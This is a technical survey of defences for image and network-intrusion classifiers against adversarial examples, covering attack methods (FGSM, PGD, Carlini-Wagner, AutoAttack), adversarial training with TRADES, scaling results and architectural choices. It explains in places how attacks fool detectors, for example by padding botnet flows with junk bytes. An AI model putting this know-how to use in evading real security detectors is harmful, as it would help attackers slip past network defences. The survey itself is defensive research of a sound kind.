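# Combining adversarial training, input preprocessing and architectural changes to defend classifiers against adversarial attacks

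## The attacks, the three layers of defence and the measures of success

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "normal" or "malicious" for a record of network traffic. Most classifiers now learn from labelled examples, and they do well on inputs that resemble those examples but much worse on inputs chosen to fool them. Spammers were already getting past filters in the early 2000s by adding innocent words to their messages, and since about 2013 researchers have known that deep neural networks fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice. A hybrid defence protects a classifier by training the network on attacked inputs, cleaning or randomising each input before it reaches the network, and changing the network's structure.

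### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved each pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image-recognition network, gave it. On the network's scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

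Many network intrusion detectors take flows as input. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines, recording how long it lasted and how many packets and bytes went each way. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) modifies flows produced by botnets (groups of hijacked computers) by making them last slightly longer or adding junk bytes and packets. Small increases were enough to get flows past the detector.

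"Slightly" means different things for images and network traffic. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack on an image as one that changes the classifier's answer but not the answer of a person looking at the same picture. People don't look at network flows, so the requirement there is that the traffic stays valid and the attack inside it still works.

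### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Makers of malware detectors, for example, may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Without stated limits, a claim of robustness is untestable or trivially false. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel's value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

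For images, the usual limit is a norm bound, a cap ε (epsilon) on the distance between the original and altered inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, so capping it limits how much each value changes but not how many values change.

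An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ bound of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This is the usual bound on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the public benchmark RobustBench uses 4/255, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026). An L2 bound of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift one colour value by half its range if the others stay unchanged, but it rules out shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. Robustness figures are therefore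 hard to interpret without both the norm and the size of the bound, ε.

Network flows need a different kind of limit, because an attacker does not control every number in a flow record. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) restricts the attacker to 42 features that the sending machine can influence, such as its own packet counts, sizes and timing. The victim's replies and the protocol fields stay fixed. The bound is again L∞, on a standardised logarithmic scale, and a budget of up to 0.2 lets the attacker at most roughly double a typical feature. In *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), the attacker modifies the packets themselves, splitting them or changing the delays between them without breaking the network protocol.

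Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails under such a bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument is fair for photographs but weaker for network traffic, where a detector might fail only against changes that no real sender could make.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and its defences. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. A transfer attacker sends no queries, but builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes that they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended CIFAR-10 model against the same seven-step attack, using three different models to build the adversarial examples. The defended model classified 50.0% of the images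 correctly when the attacker used the model itself, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% when the copy had no defence.

Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners guard the parameters, and regard transfer as the more serious practical threat. Researchers nevertheless usually assume full access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues add a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. White-box results are the better measure of a defence, because a good result against transferred examples may only mean that the attacker chose a poor substitute model, as the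 gap between 64.2% and 86.0% suggests.

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence and aimed at all its parts together. White-box access does not guarantee that an attack is adaptive, because an attacker who knows every parameter can still run a standard attack on the network alone and ignore the filter in front of it. Standard attacks can leave a defence's weaknesses undetected. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

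### How the standard attacks work

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Most attacks instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction to move each input value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every value by the full ε:

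x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

For example, a classifier with two features might compute the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and answer "positive" when s is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.3), whose correct label is "positive", scores 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient with respect to the input is about (−0.85, +1.28), so the signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the attack moves the input to (0.5, 0.4). The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the classifier answers "negative".

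The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3). FGSM is exact for a linear model, so no other change within the bound lowers the score further. With many inputs, the same sum gets large. At ε = 8/255, the two-feature score would move by only 0.16 and the classification would not change. But the score of a linear classifier reading the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights averaging just 0.1 in size, would move by about 9.6. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness of neural networks to the same accumulation of tiny changes, since these networks behave in a largely linear way. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score tend to cancel.

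A deep network is not exactly linear, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide for a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back inside the bound if it leaves. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point near the original image. One defended CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 56.1% of images under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness by about ten percentage points, and Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM should never be the only attack in a test.

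The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the question the other way round, looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and f is a penalty that reaches zero once the target class has the highest score. The constant c sets how much misclassification counts against distance, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. The result can be very close to the original. In one extreme case Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

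All of these methods have settings, and a defender who sets them badly gets a flattering result. AutoAttack removes the choice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combine four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, using the ordinary training loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
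- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Using different attacks matters because some defences rely on gradient masking, which hides the direction an attack should follow without removing the adversarial examples. One CIFAR-10 model in the study had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and a published accuracy under attack of 31.4%. The first attack left it at 89.48% and Square Attack at 35.82%, but the other two reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it remains a popular benchmark according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). It suits fixed, differentiable models best, and defences with random or non-differentiable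 parts need attacks designed for them.

### The three layers

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains the network to classify them correctly. Architectural changes alter the network's structure, such as its width, its connections or the functions its units compute. Input preprocessing transforms each input before classification to remove or disrupt an attack. Preprocessing that uses a generative model to rebuild a clean version of the input is called purification.

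The path from input to decision runs like this:

input → preprocessing → core model → decision

The core model is the classifier without preprocessing, detectors or other added parts. Two of the three defence layers are part of it. The architecture determines its structure, and adversarial training, which finishes before the system goes into use, changes only its parameters. Some systems add an adversarial-input detector, which flags or rejects inputs it classifies as manipulated. The detector can run before the core model or read the model's internal signals. Surveys classify detectors differently. Fenaux and colleagues treat detection as a separate family of defences, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues list detector sub-networks under changes to the model.

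Designers combine layers because single defences tend to be specialised. Chattopadhyay and colleagues find that a defence often works against particular attacks but that none works against all of them. Designers hope that an attacker will need a single change that both survives preprocessing and fools a hardened network, and that such changes will be rare. They also hope to preserve some accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a core model that receives partly cleaned images might need only milder adversarial training. Combining layers does not guarantee either benefit. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who combines techniques to justify why the combination is useful and to test the system with parts removed.

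### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. When several attacks are tried, an input counts as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack fools the system on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but robust accuracy is 40% because the system classifies only four images correctly under both.

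Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Defended models also tend to do worse on ordinary inputs, mostly because of how they are trained. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 94.02% for 12 undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones. The two groups differ in more than their defences, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the defences reduce clean accuracy.

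"Detection" has two meanings in this field, and papers on network security often need both. An intrusion detector's detection accuracy is its clean accuracy, meaning how often it correctly classifies ordinary traffic and ordinary attacks. An adversarial-input detector looks for signs of manipulation. A system can be very good at one task and useless at the other. If a botnet pads its flows with junk bytes, the intrusion detector may still label them "botnet", while the adversarial-input detector may flag the tampering without identifying the traffic as a botnet's.

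The invented results below are for four image classifiers. A rejected input counts as a failure in every accuracy column.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM only | Robust accuracy | Ordinary inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no defence | 95% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| B: preprocessing only | 92% | 85% | 4% | 0% |
| C: adversarial training | 86% | 58% | 48% | 0% |
| D: C plus an adversarial-input detector | 79% | 55% | 46% | 10% |

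A, B and C each have the highest score in one of the accuracy columns. B does very well against the weaker attack but poorly against a stronger one. D's makers could report a clean accuracy of 88% by excluding the inputs it refuses (79 correct out of 90 accepted). They added the detector to reduce wrong labels on attacked images, but none of the columns shows that benefit.

Even the ranking of A and C depends on how many inputs come from attackers. If attackers send fewer than about 16% of the inputs, A gives more correct answers overall than C. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and a mistake chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than a random one.

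## Training the core model on attacked inputs

In the invented table above, adversarial training lowered system C's clean accuracy by nine percentage points and raised its robust accuracy by 48. Early real results were close to that. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255, an undefended network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images has 87.14% and 44.04%. The best networks since then have improved on both of the latter figures, largely through more training data and computing power.

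### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the attacker's change, f_θ the network with parameters θ, L the loss, and E the average over the training data. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss on each image, and the defender chooses θ to minimize the average of those maximum losses. Nobody can find the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. The trained network resists the changes PGD finds, but there is no proof that it resists all others.

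Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten PGD steps in each training step, which runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Attack every image with PGD, starting from a random point within the bound and moving each colour value by 2/255 at every step.
3. Compute the training loss using the attacked images, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.

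A colour value of 120, for example, might start at 123 after the random shift. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which is outside the permitted range of 112 to 128, so the attack resets it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range, so the attack can still succeed from a bad starting point.

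Each training step changes the network's parameters, so adversarial examples made for the old parameters may no longer work. The attack therefore has to be rerun for every batch, which accounts for most of the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An ordinary training step takes about 3, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. A PGD step takes about 2, because it needs gradients for the image but not for the parameters, so ten steps take 20. Their training loss, TRADES, adds one pass to record the network's outputs on the clean images, two to compare clean and attacked outputs, and a backward pass equivalent to four. The total is 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

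Adversarial training adds computation only during training. The trained network takes no more computation to run than an undefended one of the same design, whereas preprocessing adds computation for every input. Some forms of adversarial training use less computation to generate the attacks, but the three entries that RobustBench labels as fast training, all from 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies between 43% and 45%.

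### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of inputs that a network gets wrong under attack, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right at first but wrong after some change within the bound, because the input lies too close to the boundary between two classes. No input counts towards both, so they add up to robust error. Subtracting the accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard gives the split for four networks:

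| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

The boundary errors are minimums, since a better attack could raise them. Mądry's and Zhang's networks have the same architecture. Zhang's has 2.2 points more natural error but 11.3 points less boundary error (measured at a slightly smaller perturbation bound, 7.9/255).

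Zhang and colleagues built the TRADES loss from this split, with one term for each kind of error:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The maximum is over all inputs x′ within ε of x. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual training loss, which is small when the network gives the clean image's correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack and is zero when they do not change. The KL term does not use the label, so it would be zero for a network that gave every image the same probabilities. The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack.

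Suppose a confident network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while a less confident network gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The confident network has a cross-entropy of 0.11 on the clean image and a divergence of 0.23 between its two predictions. The less confident one has 0.36 and 0.02. The loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the divergence. At β = 1 the confident network has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.38. At β = 5 the less confident network does, 0.46 against 1.24. Both networks give the correct class the same probability under attack, so in this case the larger β lowers confidence on the clean image without raising it on the attacked one.

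Something similar can happen in real training. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, with five values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy changed little, peaking at 71.31% at β = 3 and ranging from 71.22% at β = 2 to 70.69% at β = 6. For WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, earlier work had found that 5 was best. So β trades clean accuracy for robustness only over part of its range, and that part depends on the network. Before relying on preprocessing to allow milder adversarial training, it therefore makes sense to check whether lowering β reduces robustness at all.

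### Why clean accuracy falls

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a noisy number that leans very slightly towards the class. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of 1, each one has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their mean has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to get more than 95% accuracy on clean inputs.

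An attacker who may change each value by 0.06 can move every weak feature's average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is safe, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

The limit on robust accuracy can be derived by counting mistakes. Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is right on 9,500 and wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so when the strong and weak features disagree, it can follow the strong one in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%. The attack creates the same disagreement on all 9,500 inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these from ordinary disagreements, so it again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right. On the other 500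 inputs, every feature now points to the wrong class, and a classifier that already makes 100 mistakes on ordinary disagreements gets none of them right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

If the strong feature is right with probability p, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. Here p is 0.95 and the clean error is 1%, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that ignores the weak features is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this problem, robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points, however much training data is used.

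The proof is sound, but its assumptions may not hold for photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual attack bound of 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker therefore cannot move an image even halfway to one of another class, so some classifier can correctly label every image and every altered version within the bound. In the Tsipras problem no such classifier exists, because the attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training methods that do not make networks smooth enough near the data or do not extend that smoothness to new images. Their argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but it does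 not show that one can be found from 50,000 training images.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how a shortage of data can produce a trade-off even when a single classifier would be best on both measures. In their curve-fitting example, the true function is a rising staircase, and the learner sees only a few points on it. A straight line through these points is roughly right everywhere. Robustness requires the curve to be flat around each point, since a small change in the input should not change the answer, but flattening it there can push it far from the staircase between the points. With enough points, the learner could recover both the steps and the overall slope. The paper proposes having an ordinary network label a large number of unlabelled images, then training adversarially on all the images,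 old and new. A network trained in much the same way, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), has a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the RobustBench leaderboard, better on both than the deeper network of Mądry and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues provide further evidence that data matter, using images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step. They trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated CIFAR-10 images:

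| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rise by about 17 points between the first row and the fourth. Part of this gain is not evidence about the trade-off, because vision transformers overfit small datasets even in ordinary training, and the experiment includes no undefended transformer trained on the same mixtures. Still, extra images of the same kind could not have recovered so much clean accuracy if the images themselves forced most of the loss. A shortage of data probably explains much of the measured trade-off on CIFAR-10, though some of it may remain with any amount of data.

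### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the new network and leave out what an undefended one would achieve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, fills in the missing figure for 186 networks from RobustBench. The method is a subtraction: the clean accuracy of the robust network minus that of an undefended reference. Bunzel uses several references, among them the best and the median entries on Papers with Code, a public collection of published results, and an undefended network with the same or a related architecture. The average gaps, in percentage points, are:

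| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best entry | Gap to median entry | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

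CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many images. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, which fits the explanation that scarce data causes it, although finer distinctions between classes would also make robustness harder to achieve.

Bunzel warns that a comparison with the best or median entry does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because these collections mix very different architectures. The undefended ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low end includes networks that learned from only one or a few examples per class, so the median depends heavily on which papers are included. On CIFAR-10, comparing with a matched architecture instead of the best entry shrinks the 12-point gap by about a third.

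Even the matched comparison is rough. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, no one had published a clean accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the figure for a related one. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is assigned the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The reference for WideResNet-28-10 is higher, at 96.0%, although that network has far fewer parameters than WideResNet-70-16. RobustBench's own undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 94.78%, so the choice of reference can change an individual result by more than one percentage point.

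Many robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images that were not used to train the undefended references, which makes the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. The averages also include old and failed defences, which make the loss look larger. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy below 2%, and a small network from 2020, built so that its robustness could be proved, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best undefended entry. The corresponding gaps are 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

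Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of a typical published CIFAR-10 network by around eight points, but a well-trained recent network can lose much less. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained on 20 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 92.16%. This is between 2.6 and 3.8 points below its undefended counterpart, depending on which reference figure for that counterpart is right. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks come, and weighing the two is part of choosing an operating point.

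### What data and scale contributed

The RobustBench leaderboard makes it possible to follow a single architecture, WideResNet-70-16, as its training data grew:

| Training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| with 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| with 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
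| with 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training recipes also changed over these years, so the table does not measure the effect of data alone. But the model in the last row trained on half as many synthetic images as the one in the row before it and did better on both measures, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects systematically. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

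loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, a and b are constants found from the experiments, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With good synthetic images, the formula implies that network size and the amount of data should increase at about the same rate. It also implies that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same computing power on more data, had a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Halving a network from its best size can be offset with only about 10% more training computation. Smaller networks are useful in a hybrid defence, where preprocessing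 also takes up running time.

With more computation, a WideResNet trained on 500 million samples, drawn from about 300 million distinct synthetic images plus the real ones, reached a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its training took more than 10²¹ operations. According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is only a rough guide, but it suggests that scale alone is very unlikely to solve the problem.

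Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images, and later the clean ones, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The attack had turned 39% of these into recognisable pictures of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

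The human figure is not a true robust accuracy, because it comes from only three labellers on the same team and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. But the invalid images expose a gap in Yang's argument. Although no real picture of a deer lies within 8/255 of a picture of a horse, other images within that distance may not look like horses. If some of them look like deer, the benchmark counts the answer "deer" as a mistake even though it matches what the image looks like.

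### The best results in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson's 73.71% first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, June 2026) also ranks it first. Several higher figures exist, but none has the same standing.

Bunzel, which ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28% robust accuracy. It is Bartoldson's network with an extra step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of Bartoldson's network without the step. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench also lists a drop for MeanSparse, from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the adapted attack, which is below the 42.66% of the best plain network.

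Kai Wang replaced the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class, and reports 76.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 74.1% for the unmodified network in the same test. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The test used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and fewer attack steps than usual. Wang designed attacks for the new layer, which makes the gain of 2.3 points more believable than a result from AutoAttack alone, but it still needs an independent test.

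Wu's largest vision transformer is the strongest candidate to succeed Bartoldson's network, with a clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97%. These figures come from the team's own AutoAttack run (another table in the same paper gives the robust accuracy as 74.94%), and the network is not on the April leaderboard. The figures are less suspect than MeanSparse's because a plain vision transformer is a fixed, differentiable model, which AutoAttack is well suited to testing. The transformer was trained on about as many samples as Bartoldson's network, roughly 500 million, but they came from a smaller pool of 50 million synthetic images of slightly lower quality.

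The transformers also did well at smaller sizes. One with 85 million parameters reached 71.31%, ahead of the 70.69% of a WideResNet with 267 million. But they were harder to train. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for WideResNets, the smaller transformer reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06%, so Wu and colleagues had to use a newer optimiser called Lion. A WideResNet gained almost nothing from Lion, so the optimiser does not explain the transformers' lead. For anyone choosing a core model, the improvement in clean accuracy is at least as important as the gain in robustness. At 95.76%, this adversarially trained network is more accurate on ordinary images than RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10, though an undefended transformer trained on the same data would probably be more accurate still.

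The record for robust accuracy on ImageNet is less clear. Kai Wang lists a transformer by Xu and colleagues as first on the RobustBench leaderboard and measured its clean accuracy at 78.5% and its robust accuracy at 58.3% on 5,000 images, using the smaller bound of 4/255. Bunzel cites 62.12% for a network with MeanSparse, again under AutoAttack alone, so the CIFAR results are a reason to discount it. Training on far more data may have raised the record well beyond either figure. Wang (2024) reports in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that a very large vision transformer, trained on about a billion images from the web, beat the previous L∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. The developers ran that test themselves, and a result obtained with so much extra data shows little about what adversarial training achieves with ImageNet alone.

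Few people who build a hybrid defence can train on this scale. They can expect results closer to those in *Robust Alignment* (April 2026) for a small network trained without extra data. *Robust Alignment* lists 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PreActResNet-18 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a variant that also disturbs the network's parameters during training. With the same method, a much larger WideResNet-34-10 has 85.36% and 56.17% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Another PreActResNet-18, trained on 100 million synthetic images, has 87.35% and 58.50%. A builder with limited computing power at run time may therefore gain more from generating extra training images than from using a larger network.

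## Changing the network's architecture

The architecture of an adversarially trained network also affects its robustness. With the same data and training method, a good architectural change usually raises robust accuracy by one to three percentage points. Gains of this size are easy to overstate, because a change can hinder standard attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

### Activation functions, width, depth and stems

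Each unit of a network applies a simple function, called an activation function, to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, has a similar curve but with a rounded corner, so its slope changes only from 0.492 to 0.508 when the unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01.

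A smooth activation function helps adversarial training generate stronger adversarial examples for the network to learn from. PGD generates these examples by following the gradient in small steps, and a sudden change of slope makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the next. Xie and colleagues gave this explanation in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020).

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different activation functions and otherwise identical settings. They attacked it with a version of PGD that uses two different losses, and found that this gives almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack:

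| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.59% | 47.77% |
| ELU | 81.65% | 46.65% |
| SiLU | 83.05% | 48.54% |
| GELU | 84.59% | 49.12% |

GELU improved on ReLU by 1.0 point without an attack and by 1.35 points under attack. Like GELU, ELU at its usual setting has a slope with no jumps, but it did worse than ReLU on both measures, so smoothness alone does not guarantee a gain. Two functions with learnable parameters gained only about a quarter of a point under attack. The table gives one result per function, with no spread across repeated runs, so differences of half a point are unreliable.

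Designers can also change how a network divides its parameters between width and depth. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers, each with 16 times as many channels as the basic design (a channel is one map of features across the image). Depth allows small disturbances to compound. If every layer enlarged a disturbance by 10%, 30 layers would enlarge it about 17-fold. Width gives the network more features to use, but it also adds inputs to each sum, so more small changes can add up. The best ratio lies between the extremes, and designers can choose it separately for the early and late layers.

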